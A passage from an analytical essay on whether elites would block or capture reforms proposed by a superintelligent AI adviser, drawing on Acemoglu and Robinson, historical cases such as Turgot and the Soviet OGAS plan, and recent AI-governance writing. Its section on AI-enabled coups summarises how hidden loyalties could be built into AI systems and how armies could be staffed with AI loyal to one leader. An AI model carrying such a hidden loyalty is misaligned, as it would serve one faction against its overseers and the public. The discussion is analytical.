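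Rodrik (2014), in *When Ideas Trump Interests*, makes a different criticism, which matters more for an AI adviser. He accepts that organised interests belong in any serious account of politics, but argues that outcomes in models like these depend just as much on what the elites believe they can do. A ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model can either adopt a reform or block it. In reality, someone may think of a third option, and Rodrik argues that such an idea can change the outcome even if nobody's power has changed.

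An AI might be good at redesigning reforms so that rulers accept them. For the ruler who refused a 10% gain, it would have to raise his chance of surviving the reform from 70% to about 91%, the point at which his expected payoff (1.1 times his chance of survival) equals his payoff of 1 without the reform. Japan's leaders did something similar in the nineteenth century, when they industrialised while concentrating power in the central government.

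The drawback is that the ruler accepts such a reform because it helps him stay in office. *Leave it to losers* asks why anyone should want to keep reactionary losers in power, and answers on Acemoglu's behalf that his models describe what rulers do without recommending it. An AI adviser that proposes reforms could not avoid the question so easily. If it proposed only what rulers would accept, it would tend to choose plans that made the public richer and the government harder to remove.

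## Which elites gain from AI and which lose

The models of blocking have a single ruler, and everybody else is a citizen or a would-be ruler. Actual governments depend on several groups with lasting power, and the same AI can make one of them richer and put another out of work. Suppose an AI proposes that software decide small legal claims, with a right of appeal to a human judge, cutting the time a case takes from a year to a day. The finance minister saves money, and the company that supplies the software wins a contract. Lawyers lose fees, which makes them economic losers. Judges keep their salaries but lose control over thousands of decisions a year, which makes them political losers. These groups would have to agree to oppose the reform before they could block it as a united elite.

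### Six groups with different stakes

Owners of the leading AI companies have the most to gain. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that if advanced systems continue to need huge investment and proprietary knowledge, a few companies would control much of the world's cognitive labour. They could then hurt a country as badly as a national strike by cutting off its access to critical software. Carvalho also expects governments to draw these companies into the security state through public-private partnerships, so their owners might end up richer but less independent. Owners have no stake in lawyers' fees and would probably support the small-claims reform, but they would have strong reason to resist a proposal to break up AI companies.

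Presidents and prime ministers gain obedient staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why rulers might prefer AI to civil servants. An AI under their control will not build a following of its own, take bribes or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Competition with other states and the cost of human staff also push rulers to use AI. The danger for politicians is that they come to ask the AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, so that they still sign the laws but decide very little.

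Police forces, armies and intelligence agencies gain better surveillance and weapons, while the people who staff them lose bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot antagonise its soldiers too far, because they can overthrow it or let others do so. A general with a thousand drones and few soldiers looks stronger than his predecessors until the president can command the drones directly. Carvalho gives the example of the samurai, whose swordsmanship eventually counted for little against conscripts with modern rifles.

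Landowners might gain without doing anything. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, expects anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, to rise sharply in value if AI makes humanity far richer and more numerous. A land tax would then raise more money and provoke stronger opposition.

The prospects of other inherited fortunes are less clear. Alexander is answering an essay which argues that AI will freeze the distribution of wealth, because everyone will have equally good investment advice and earn the same return. But the fastest growth in an economic upheaval tends to come from new companies that outsiders find hard to buy into. If newcomers take a tenth of the old owners' share in each generation of companies, the old owners hold 35% of the economy after ten generations and 12% after twenty. They may still be far richer than before, but they would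 have less power.

Senior officials draw power from knowing how the state works and from their discretion in applying its rules. A minister who can get a draft bill and a legal opinion from an AI within minutes needs these officials less. Many of them have secure jobs and would lose influence long before they lost pay. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, this makes them more dangerous opponents than people who only lose money. Other officials would gain, such as those who choose the government's AI systems, write their instructions and audit their results.

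Lawyers and doctors earn part of their income as rent, because licensing keeps competitors out. AI threatens their fees, and Goldman Sachs estimated early on that it could automate 44% of legal work. But a licence can remain valuable even after the skill behind it stops being scarce. If only a member of the bar may sign a contract for a client, a senior partner can have an AI write fifty contracts a day and charge for his signature on each. He profits as long as clients cannot use AI without him, so he would welcome the technology and fight any reform of the licence. The junior lawyers who used to draft the contracts would lose their jobs.

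### Ruling without workers, soldiers or officials

Some writers expect the powerful to welcome AI because it frees them from depending on other people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens because citizens vote and, less visibly, because states need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. That need gave even autocrats a reason to educate the population, and they believe this investment helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. If AI does most of the work, guards the regime and drafts the laws, the need disappears. Elections might continue, but a government would face weaker consequences for ignoring their results. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry and company replaces people when AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.

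A closely related argument, known as the intelligence curse, compares AI with oil. Suppose a government collects 90 from its people's earnings and 10 from AI companies, and a better school system would cost it 5 a year and raise earnings by a tenth. The extra revenue is 9, so the schools pay for themselves. If the government instead collects 10 from earnings and 90 from AI companies, the same schools bring in 1 and still cost 5, so it would need some other reason to build them. Oil states at least know that their wells will run dry and that they may need productive citizens one day, whereas governments that depend on AI revenue have no similar reason to expect it to end.

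A shift of this kind would show up in public accounts long before anyone could measure its political effects. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a secure ruler has no reason to block growth. But if data centres supplied his revenue, even he would accept the AI's plan for the electricity grid and have no interest in its plan for schools.

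*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to seizures of power. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. The report describes three ways AI could undo this. A leader could fill the army and the administration with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others later trust. A handful of people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. The most likely perpetrators would be heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, though the report makes no claim about how many such people would want to seize power. All of this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

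Carvalho argues that if elites no longer needed anyone else, they would have an incentive to unwind twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and none to support a universal basic income for people whom AI had put out of work. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and thinks the economy might even shrink. His essay opens with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yoghurt gives the American government a plan to eliminate the national debt, and the government causes a disaster by failing to follow it exactly. Carvalho suggests reading the yoghurt as the new elite that AI will create, though most viewers take it for an AI.

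In all these accounts, some members of elites lose power. Davidson and colleagues observe that after an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines. A general who helps a president automate the army is therefore removing the president's reason to keep him. If he sees this, he will want rules that stop any one person from commanding all the machines, and so will the president's party colleagues and the judges. Davidson and colleagues place some hope in this, arguing that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against a coup by anyone, because they don't know who would win.

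### Why dependence may not be everything

Oil states provide a partial test of the claim that rulers neglect people they do not need. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Resource income alone evidently does not determine how a ruler treats his people.

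Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in most Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let a state predict unrest and shut it down early, which would remove that threat. Norway offers more reason for hope. It had been a stable democracy with a competent and fairly honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each inhabitant. These cases suggest that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a great deal, but human officials and voters ran Norway's institutions, and AI might weaken both.

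Alexander gives the most direct argument that democratic taxation could survive. He assumes nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, either because rival AI companies hold one another in check or because the government controls many AIs itself. Ordinary democratic rules would then still apply. Voters who reject wealth taxes today, while growth depends on capitalists, might be more willing to tax immortal plutocrats who do no work. He finds this outcome "pretty likely". The tax would only have to keep fortunes growing more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew by 8% a year and fortunes by 5% after tax, the fortunes would halve relative to the economy in about 25 years.

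Alexander does not expect a wealth tax soon, since prominent politicians and economists have campaigned hard for one and lost. He would rather make sure that the government is still democratic when the time comes. He suggests, among other things, checking whether developers instruct their models to obey the company or the government when the two conflict.

Alexander's disagreement with Davidson and colleagues is about who commands the government's AI. Instructing the AI to obey the government protects the state from a company's ambitious chief executive, but not from an ambitious president, unless the AI also refuses the president's unlawful orders. Alexander's argument would hold in a country where several people control the government's AI, but not where one person does.

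### Shaping opinion when persuasion is cheap

An elite that must win votes can also change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for any policy and can pay to shift public opinion. The elite's preferred policy changes with circumstances, and changing many people's opinions costs disproportionately more than changing a few.

Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the elite in any year, and moving a share x of the public costs 10x². This year the elite wants policy A, which 70% of the public already support. Next year it is equally likely to want A or B. If it wants B, it will have to move 20% of the public at a cost of 0.4, so doing nothing now has an expected cost of 0.2. If it instead cuts support for A to about 63% this year, it pays roughly 0.04 now and expects to pay 0.09 next year, or 0.13 in all. The elite therefore spends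 money to weaken support for a policy it currently favours, because an evenly divided public is cheaper to steer. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull" and proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split.

Cheaper persuasion gives this elite more reason to weaken a public consensus. If 95% of the public supported A, the elite would leave opinion alone, because creating doubt would cost too much. If persuasion cost half as much, the elite would cut support to 80%.

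When support for A starts at 70%, an elite with no rival divides the public, but the presence of a rival can lead it to build a consensus instead. Suppose opponents with exactly opposite preferences will govern next year. They would be willing to move up to 32% of the public, since moving more would cost more than 1. If the first elite leaves support at 70%, its opponents will get whatever policy they want. The first elite does better to raise support to about 82%, just beyond what its opponents would be willing to reverse. This costs 0.14 and gives it an even chance of still having the policy it wants next year, which is worth 0.5.

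The consensus lasts only while persuasion is fairly expensive. In this example, once moving half the public costs less than 1, opponents can overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, opinion drifts towards an even split again when persuasion is very cheap, because neither side can build support that the other cannot overturn.

The model assumes that elites can always move opinion by paying to do so, and that the side out of office stays silent until its turn. "Polarised" here means evenly divided, not necessarily hostile. The elite could also be benevolent and waiting for the public to catch up. Even so, the model describes a way to obstruct an AI's reform that would leave few traces. A cabinet opposed to a land tax with 70% support would not have to override the majority if it could first reduce that support to 49%.

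### Displaced professionals as an opposition

Horses are the extreme case of workers who could not resist a new technology. The United States had 21 million horses in 1900 and 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. People can organise to resist, though some do it much better than others. One theory of revolutions holds that misery alone rarely brings down a regime, because discontented people need leaders with education, connections and ambition. Those leaders tend to come from counter-elites, people who expected to join the elite but could not.

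On this theory, lawyers are an especially likely source of revolutionary leaders. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all had legal training. America had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. By 2020 about a quarter of new law graduates started on salaries of around $190,000 and about half on around $60,000, with very few in between. If AI takes over the work of junior lawyers, many more graduates will have large debts and no route to the career they trained for.

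The theory may exaggerate the danger. The number of young adults, who supply most revolutionaries, peaked in America in the late 2010s and has been falling since. Counter-elites also want positions for themselves, so instead of opposing AI they might promise to take it over and run it for the people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects organised conflict between an "AI-loyalist" bloc of owners, employees, suppliers and others whose living depends on the AI industry, and opposing blocs of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. He therefore thinks it implausible that, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, every feedback between AI and society makes matters worse and people slide into powerlessness without serious opposition. He notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.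 Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

Each of these blocs would include both elites and ordinary people. An electrician at a data centre would side with the billionaire who owns it, and a judge might side with a translator who has been made redundant. But Jedlička concedes that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He shows that Kulveit and colleagues have left something out, but not that the opposition would win.

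Delay may also help the loyalists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways in which governments could become unable to restrain AI development if they later decided to, and judges how reversible each one is. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, and society's dependence on their products difficult to reverse. The least reversible cases are technical. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can then run it, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo.

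His ratings are judgements, and he admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. Still, the ratings suggest a risk for heads of government. A president may indulge AI companies because their systems strengthen him against parliament and the civil service, then discover years later that he cannot restrain the companies either.

### Telling resistance from capture

A government that buys AI for every ministry may look open to change while refusing every proposal that would make it share power. This is capture, in which an elite takes the benefits of AI for itself. Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect gives reason to expect capture, since many productive uses of AI do not make a ruler easier to remove. Recognising it requires looking at which proposals a government accepts. The examples below are hypothetical.

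| Proposal | A government that resists AI | A government that captures AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to read hospital scans | Refuses | Accepts |
| Use AI to find tax evasion by small businesses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Use the same AI on the accounts of ministers and party donors | Refuses | Refuses |
| Publish the advice that AI gives the cabinet | Refuses | Refuses |
| Let courts inspect the instructions given to police AI | Refuses | Refuses |

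The two proposals on tax evasion are the most informative pair because they use the same technology. A minister who doubts its accuracy should object to both, so one who trusts it to accuse a shopkeeper but not a donor probably has some other reason for objecting.

Many real proposals mix the two kinds of change. A single AI system for welfare payments could get money to poor families within hours and also show the president's office every citizen's finances. If elites accepted such a system, that would be weak evidence about whether they would resist reform. The terms they agreed to would be better evidence, such as whether an independent body can inspect the system and whether the next government could dismantle it.

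The same comparison works for a profession. A medical association that forbids its members to use AI for diagnosis may sincerely believe the technology is unsafe. If it lets doctors rely on AI but campaigns to stop nurses and patients from using the same system, it is more likely to be protecting doctors' exclusive right to diagnose.

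## Historical cases of ruling groups facing reform

Acemoglu and Robinson had Francis I of Austria and Nicholas I of Russia in mind when they modelled a ruler who blocks a beneficial change. Both reigned when the rest of Europe could already see what steam engines and factories were doing in Britain. They could have copied Britain without an adviser to discover the reform for them, but for decades they mostly refused.

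### Railways in Austria and Russia

Francis, who ruled the Habsburg Empire, turned down plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to the historian Jerome Blum. Since the 1790s his officials had feared that factories would create an industrial working class that would spread the ideas of the French Revolution, so they opposed large enterprises and tried to keep people on the land. This suited the nobility, who lived partly on labour and dues that peasants owed them and whose estates a revolutionary government could easily have seized.

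The empire got its first steam line only after Francis died in 1835. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, his successors kept to the same policy until the revolution of 1848, after which the state freed the peasants and promoted industry vigorously. The change was more gradual than that, since a horse-drawn railway was already running in 1832 and the government began building steam lines itself in the early 1840s. The timing also fits the model poorly, because a dynasty that has just survived a revolution has more reason to fear change. Perhaps the explanation is that emancipation ended the feudal dues, and with them much of what the nobility had been protecting.

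Nicholas I came to the Russian throne in 1825, during a revolt by army officers. His government feared that industry would gather potential revolutionaries in the cities, that railways would let them move around, and that education would turn people against the monarchy. Landowners depended on serfs, who could not legally leave. Count Kankrin, the finance minister, rejected proposals for railways, arguing that they encouraged "frequent and useless travel".

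Acemoglu and Robinson state that Russia built only one railway line in the thirty years of Nicholas I's reign, but at least two opened: a short line near St Petersburg in 1837 and the state line from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1851. Nicholas was evidently willing to build railways when he saw a use for them, and Kankrin, his finance minister, worried about their expense as well as the travel they would encourage. Still, when Nicholas died in 1855, Britain had roughly ten times as much track as Russia.

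Alexander II became tsar while Russia was losing the Crimean War, on its own territory, to Britain, France and their allies. He concluded that technical inferiority left the country open to attack. He began building railways on a large scale, introduced courts on the western model, gave local government more responsibilities and freed the serfs. Industry grew quickly afterwards, which suggests that earlier policy had been holding it back.

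Nicholas's fears were well founded. Industrialisation produced a small but growing working class, a wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903, and then the revolution of 1905, while the landed gentry declined. An adviser who had told Nicholas that railways would make Russia richer would have been right, but probably would not have changed his mind, because he objected to the social changes that would come with the wealth. A better argument would have been that Russia might lose a war without railways, which Alexander recognised only after a defeat.

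### Landed elites that let industry grow

In the early seventeenth century, England's government was suspicious of industry and distrusted social mobility and the rapid enrichment of capitalists. It used laws inherited from Elizabeth I to control where industry could settle and where labourers could go. Two centuries later, a landed aristocracy governed the most industrial country in the world and, on balance, supported industrialisation.

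Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why Britain's aristocracy did not block industrialisation. The House of Lords protected landed interests until the Liberal government after 1906. Aristocrats extended the vote gradually, through concessions they controlled. Many of them had money in trade as well as land, and few still relied on feudal labour. Industrialisation did not require democracy either. On the eve of American independence, between 50% and 80% of white men in the colonies could vote, compared with 10% to 15% of men in Britain.

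But the British aristocracy eventually lost its power, and Acemoglu and Robinson ask in a footnote why it did not foresee this and block industry in time. Part of the answer must be that the process took more than a century. A landowner deciding in 1780 whether to let a canal cross his estate had little reason to care what would happen to the House of Lords in 1911. If an AI's reforms had the same effect within one parliament, today's ruling elite would care a great deal. In the model, speed favours reform, but the British case suggests that it can also increase resistance by making it easier for elites to foresee their loss of power.

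Germany is a more useful comparison, because the same class first resisted industry and then accepted it. Before 1848 the Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, opposed factories in their region because they feared socialism and did not want Polish workers to take part in industrialisation. The Prussian state was interested mainly in industry with military uses and at first distrusted railways. From the 1850s the Junkers moved towards an alliance with the industrialists, which historians call the coalition of iron and rye.

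The Junkers, Prussia's landowning nobility, did well out of German unification. The 1871 constitution gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, which was enough for its conservative elite to stop most national legislation it disliked. From the late 1870s the Junkers also obtained tariffs on imported grain, which kept up the value of their land as industry grew. This is the clearest historical support for the idea that a group sure of its power will let its income fall and then vote itself compensation. German workers paid for that compensation through higher bread prices, and the country industrialised under a constitution that left the old elite in charge.

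The United States had no such elite to reassure, apart from Southern planters. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that American politicians promoted growth because voters could easily remove them, and cite heavy public subsidies for railways. But few Americans lived on feudal rents, so few had much reason to resist. The American case therefore cannot separate the effect of competitive elections from the effect of having few people who stood to lose.

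### Turgot's edicts of 1776

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot was one of the closest examples of an expert adviser in power in the eighteenth century. He was an economist who had governed the poor region around Limoges for thirteen years. There he had replaced the corvée, the unpaid labour that peasants owed on the royal roads, with a tax. Louis XVI made him controller-general, in effect finance minister, in August 1774.

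In early 1776, Turgot presented the king with six edicts. One abolished the corvée across the kingdom and made landowners, including nobles, pay for the roads. Another abolished most of the guilds, which decided who could practise a trade. The rest mostly removed duties and offices that made food and other goods more expensive in Paris.

Guild masters and people who had bought the abolished offices would have lost income. The nobles objected less to the amount of the road tax, which was small, than to losing an exemption from such burdens that helped distinguish them from peasants. The judges of the Parlement of Paris, a high court that had to register royal laws, were mostly landowning nobles. They registered one minor edict and protested against the others, arguing that French society rested on separate orders with separate duties. Inside the government, the keeper of the seals defended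 the nobles' exemption. Some critics had the more practical worry that a later minister would spend the road money on something else.

The king backed Turgot. On 12 March he held a *lit de justice*, a ceremony in which his presence compelled the court to register the edicts, making them law. Two months later he dismissed Turgot. The chief minister, Maurepas, had turned against Turgot, the queen resented him after a quarrel over an ambassador, and he had argued against the cost of supporting the American rebels. Turgot's successor brought back the corvée and a modified form of the guilds that same year. The monarchy replaced the corvée with a tax again in 1787, and the revolutionaries abolished the guilds in 1791.

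Turgot had done what people hope a superintelligent adviser would do. He had tested one of the main reforms in the province around Limoges, explained it well and convinced the head of state. Its success there did not win over the judges, because they objected to the principle of a common tax. Persuading the king was not enough, because the people who stood to lose from the reforms had access to him every day and needed only to get rid of Turgot. The Ottoman sultan Selim III, unlike Louis, stood by his reforms and was deposed for it.

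Some of the opposition had better reasons. Turgot freed the grain trade in September 1774, a poor harvest followed, and in the spring of 1775 people around Paris rioted over the price of bread. The rioters were hungry people, not an elite protecting its privileges. Freer trade may well have been right in the long run, but a courtier who concluded that Turgot trusted his theories too much had some evidence.

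### OGAS, a plan to compute the Soviet economy

The closest precedent for a reform worked out by a machine is OGAS (from the Russian for All-State Automated System), a Soviet plan of the 1960s to manage the economy through a national computer network. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, devised the plan. Much of the inside story comes from recollections he dictated to his daughter in January 1982, shortly before he died. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* reproduces these recollections, which are detailed and bitter and give only Glushkov's side.

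Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who ran the Defence Ministry's first computing centre, had already tried something similar. In January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a network of computer centres for managing the economy. According to Kitov and Kitova, the colonel's son and Glushkov's daughter, the leadership approved everything in the letter except the network. Later that year Kitov proposed that the armed forces and the economy share the same centres, since the army would not need all their capacity in peacetime. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the military did not want civilian work on its machines. Kitov had also criticised how the ministry handled computing, and he lost his post and his party membership.

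Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy prime minister, gave Glushkov a similar task in November 1962. Over the following year, Glushkov visited at least a hundred factories, mines, farms and offices to learn how they worked. In his design, about 20,000 local computing centres would collect data from enterprises and offices, and fast links would join around 100 main centres in the large industrial cities. Officials could consult the data from anywhere in the network, and it would feed mathematical models that helped plan production. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still have made decisions by plan, but would have used models to predict where the economy would balance. Glushkov also wanted electronic money, until the president of the Academy of Sciences advised him that it would only cause controversy.

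OGAS threatened many officials' control, though few stood to lose their salaries. A ministry that alone knew what its factories could produce could bargain hard over targets and supplies, and OGAS would have made those figures visible to others. The Central Statistical Administration would no longer have been the main source of economic data.

By 1964 a government commission had removed the economic models from the plan and kept the network. Starovsky, the head of the Statistical Administration, argued that Lenin himself had founded his office and that it was managing well. Kitov and Kitova record that he also objected to the cost and complexity. The government then gave the project to Starovsky's office to rework. Two years later another commission rejected the result, and the project passed to Gosplan, the state planning agency. By 1968 Gosplan had produced only a decree that let every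 ministry build its own system, on the theory that the systems would eventually merge.

News of ARPANET, the American network that grew into the internet, revived the plan. On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and asked for a new state committee to oversee it. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was in Baku that day, and Kosygin, by then prime minister, was in Egypt. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg, and suggested automating all the country's poultry farms first. The Politburo kept the computing centres but dropped the economic models, and reduced the proposed committee to a department of an existing one. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted that this might be a mistake but thought such a revolutionary change was too difficult for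 the time being. Glushkov refused a senior post running the reduced version because he expected it to fail.

Garbuzov reportedly saw the project as a threat to his ministry. Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov had also warned Kosygin that the party would use the new committee to monitor the prime minister's own decisions. If this second-hand account is true, Kosygin turned against a plan he had commissioned himself because it would have weakened him politically.

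### How much of the failure was resistance

OGAS was also expensive and difficult. Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, a little over 1% of the state budget each year. He promised a return of at least 100 billion, which nobody could check. He also told Kosygin that the work would be more complicated than the nuclear and space programmes combined. Meanwhile a group of economists offered Kosygin a different reform, which they claimed would cost only the paper for the decree. Kosygin chose the cheaper and simpler reform, which is not the same as blocking reform, even if he chose badly.

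Opinions differ on how much the technology mattered. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, rejects technological backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military had working computer networks. He blames infighting and unregulated competition among institutions. A 1970 *Scientific American* report, quoted in *Tales of the Mirror World Part 2* (2017), also rated Soviet computer design as clever as any in the world, but it found that the quality of production lagged, and 20,000 civilian centres would have depended on production. Glushkov recalled that when he started, the planning and statistics agencies were still using mechanical calculators of a 1939 type, and no Soviet designer was working on a computer for economic purposes.

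The way the government cut the plan is better evidence of motive. Twice, officials kept the hardware and discarded the part that would have changed who made decisions. If money and machinery had been their main worry, they would have kept the mathematical models, which were cheap, and postponed the expensive network. This saved little money. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes how the state spent heavily on computers for its ministries in the 1970s. Each ministry avoided the reform and built a system that was incompatible with the others, and officials used the machines to protect their own power.

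The models were also the least proven part of OGAS, so an honest sceptic might have dropped them first but would still have wanted the ministries' computers to exchange data. Incompatible systems waste money for the country as a whole, but they suit a ministry that wants to keep its figures to itself. Poor coordination could also have produced incompatible systems without anyone intending it, so the evidence suggests bureaucratic resistance but doesn't prove that it was decisive.

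It is less clear whether OGAS would have helped the economy. The Kennedy administration took the threat seriously, and in October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president, warned that cybernetics, the science of control and communication behind such plans, would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". But according to Gerovitch, the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, and lower officials distorted many of the figures to please their superiors. OGAS would have relied on reports from the same officials. A Times Higher Education review of Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* also finds a weakness in the network's design, which was multi-tiered and rigidly directed while western engineers were building flexible networks.

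Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, doubts that anyone could have removed the resistance. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of Peters's book, Graham (2017) argues that people in a socialist system compete for prestige and influence through their institutions, so a plan that needed all the institutions to cooperate was never realistic. He reads Peters as believing the plan was realistic, and grants that nobody can settle the question. *The Shchekino Method* (Nealy, 2025) uses the history of efforts to make Soviet production more flexible to dispute the broader claim that the Soviet system was too rigid to survive.

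If Graham is right, OGAS had an important flaw as a proposal, even if its mathematics was good, because it needed the consent of the people it would weaken and offered them nothing in return. A more intelligent planner might have noticed this and designed something else. Soviet officials also never had to explain why they were rejecting a national plan computed by OGAS, because they declined to build the system that would have produced one.

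### Whether the Ottomans banned printing

Popular histories often cite the Ottoman Empire as a state that kept out a beneficial technology, the printing press, for centuries. Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Germany by the 1450s, but no Muslim ran a press in Istanbul until İbrahim Müteferrika received the sultan's permission in 1727. According to the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death.

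*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin 2012) attributes the Ottoman delay in allowing printing to the sultan's need for legitimacy. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply when his subjects believe he has a right to rule, and religious scholars supplied much of that belief. Their influence depended on controlling the spread of knowledge by word of mouth and in handwritten books. Cheap printed books would have weakened the scholars, and through them the sultan, so he restricted printing. Gunpowder weapons posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. By the eighteenth century, the sultan could rely more on powerful provincial families, so allowing printing was less of a risk to him.

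This argument adds to the account of Austria and Russia, because here the ruler protects an ally whose support he needs. But some historians doubt that there was a ban. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story to European writers and finds no good evidence for the two decrees. Jews were printing in Istanbul from the 1490s and Armenians from the 1560s. In 1588 Murad III protected merchants who were importing Arabic books printed in Europe. Perhaps Muslim readers had little use for the press, since copyists supplied the books they wanted in a form they preferred.

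Events after 1727 are consistent with either weak demand or official resistance. Müteferrika's press issued only seventeen works in its first decade and a half, which suggests weak demand. But his permission excluded religious books, which were probably the largest market, and the empire's chief religious authority approved the press on those terms. That looks like a bargain in which the scholars gave up the part of the trade they cared about least. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin's explanation could hold without a formal ban, since a ruler can discourage a technology in other ways, but it would then be harder to test. A useful invention can spread slowly even if nobody blocks it, so a historian would have to find people whom the authorities stopped from printing.

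### The Luddites and the state

England's rulers sided with the new technology during the machine-breaking of 1811 to 1816. Factory owners in Yorkshire were installing machines to finish woollen cloth, which threatened the croppers, skilled men who did this work by hand. In Nottinghamshire, the stocking-knitters' machines were old, but the knitters resented employers who used the machines to make shoddy goods with untrained labour. Both groups became known as Luddites, after an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd.

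The croppers first asked Parliament to enforce old statutes that restricted machinery, including a Tudor law against one kind of cloth-finishing mill, but Parliament repealed those statutes in 1809. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. Workers broke into workshops at night and smashed the machines. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York. The machines stayed in use, and within a generation the croppers' trade had almost vanished.

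The croppers had skill, organisation and public sympathy, but no seats in Parliament. The landowners who sat there lost nothing from a cloth-finishing machine. Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that people who lose only income seldom stop a technology fits these events well, although the croppers' poverty also mattered. The croppers received no compensation, but when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire two decades later, it compensated the slave-owners, many of whom sat in Parliament or had friends there.

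The Luddites are a poor example of elites resisting progress, because the government accepted a change that raised output and left the losses with people who could not force it to compensate them. If a superintelligent AI's reforms passed easily, they might also leave losses with people who could not demand compensation, so their passage through parliament would be weak evidence that most people gained.

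### Selection bias and other limits

Most of these cases are famous because somebody resisted, so they are not a random sample. A reform that passes without a fight leaves little for historians to write about. Suppose governments considered 100 beneficial reforms and blocked ten. If historians wrote about nine of the blocked reforms and nine of the 90 that passed, half of the known cases would be blocked reforms, although governments had blocked only one in ten. Counting famous cases therefore provides almost no evidence of how often elites resist.

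Cases of rulers accepting useful reforms are easy to find, though often forgotten. Edward Jenner published his findings on smallpox vaccination in 1798. Bavaria made vaccination compulsory in 1807, and Denmark did so in 1810. Neither country was a democracy, but a healthier population did not threaten either king. If such cases are common, rulers accept most useful advice and refuse the kind that threatens their power.

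The cases also helped to produce the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson begin their paper with the economic historian Gerschenkron's remark that the Austrian state came to see railways as carriers of revolution. Austria can therefore illustrate their model but is not an independent test of it. Comparisons within one country are somewhat stronger evidence. Russia had the same dynasty, religion and geography before and after the Crimean War, but its railway policy changed sharply. However, Alexander II became tsar during the war, and nobody can say what he would have done without the defeat.

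In hindsight, writers tend to assume that a rejected plan was good. Steam railways were, but it is still unclear whether OGAS, the proposed Soviet computer network, would have been, and Turgot's freeing of the grain trade before a poor harvest did harm. Soviet rulers also accepted some expert advice that they should have refused. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and promised larger harvests, and the biologists who opposed him were right. A government that accepted every confident plan from an adviser would have accepted Lysenko's too.

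None of these advisers was superintelligent, and it is not obvious how that affects the comparison with a superintelligent AI. A far better adviser might have foreseen Garbuzov's objection and found a way to benefit the finance ministry, as the German tariffs benefited the Junkers. It might have shown Nicholas in the 1840s how a war would go. But Turgot had already convinced his king, and Kosygin had himself asked for a plan. Neither reformer had any power over the people who could reach the ruler afterwards. Greater intelligence would help with that only if the adviser kept its access to the ruler, and in France and the Soviet Union the opponents of reform had a say in who kept that access.

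## Statistical studies of lobbies, elites and machine-breaking

Statistical studies can reduce the selection bias of famous historical cases by counting inventions whether or not they spread and proposals whether or not they passed. They also let researchers estimate the average effect of resistance.

### Lobbies and the spread of technology

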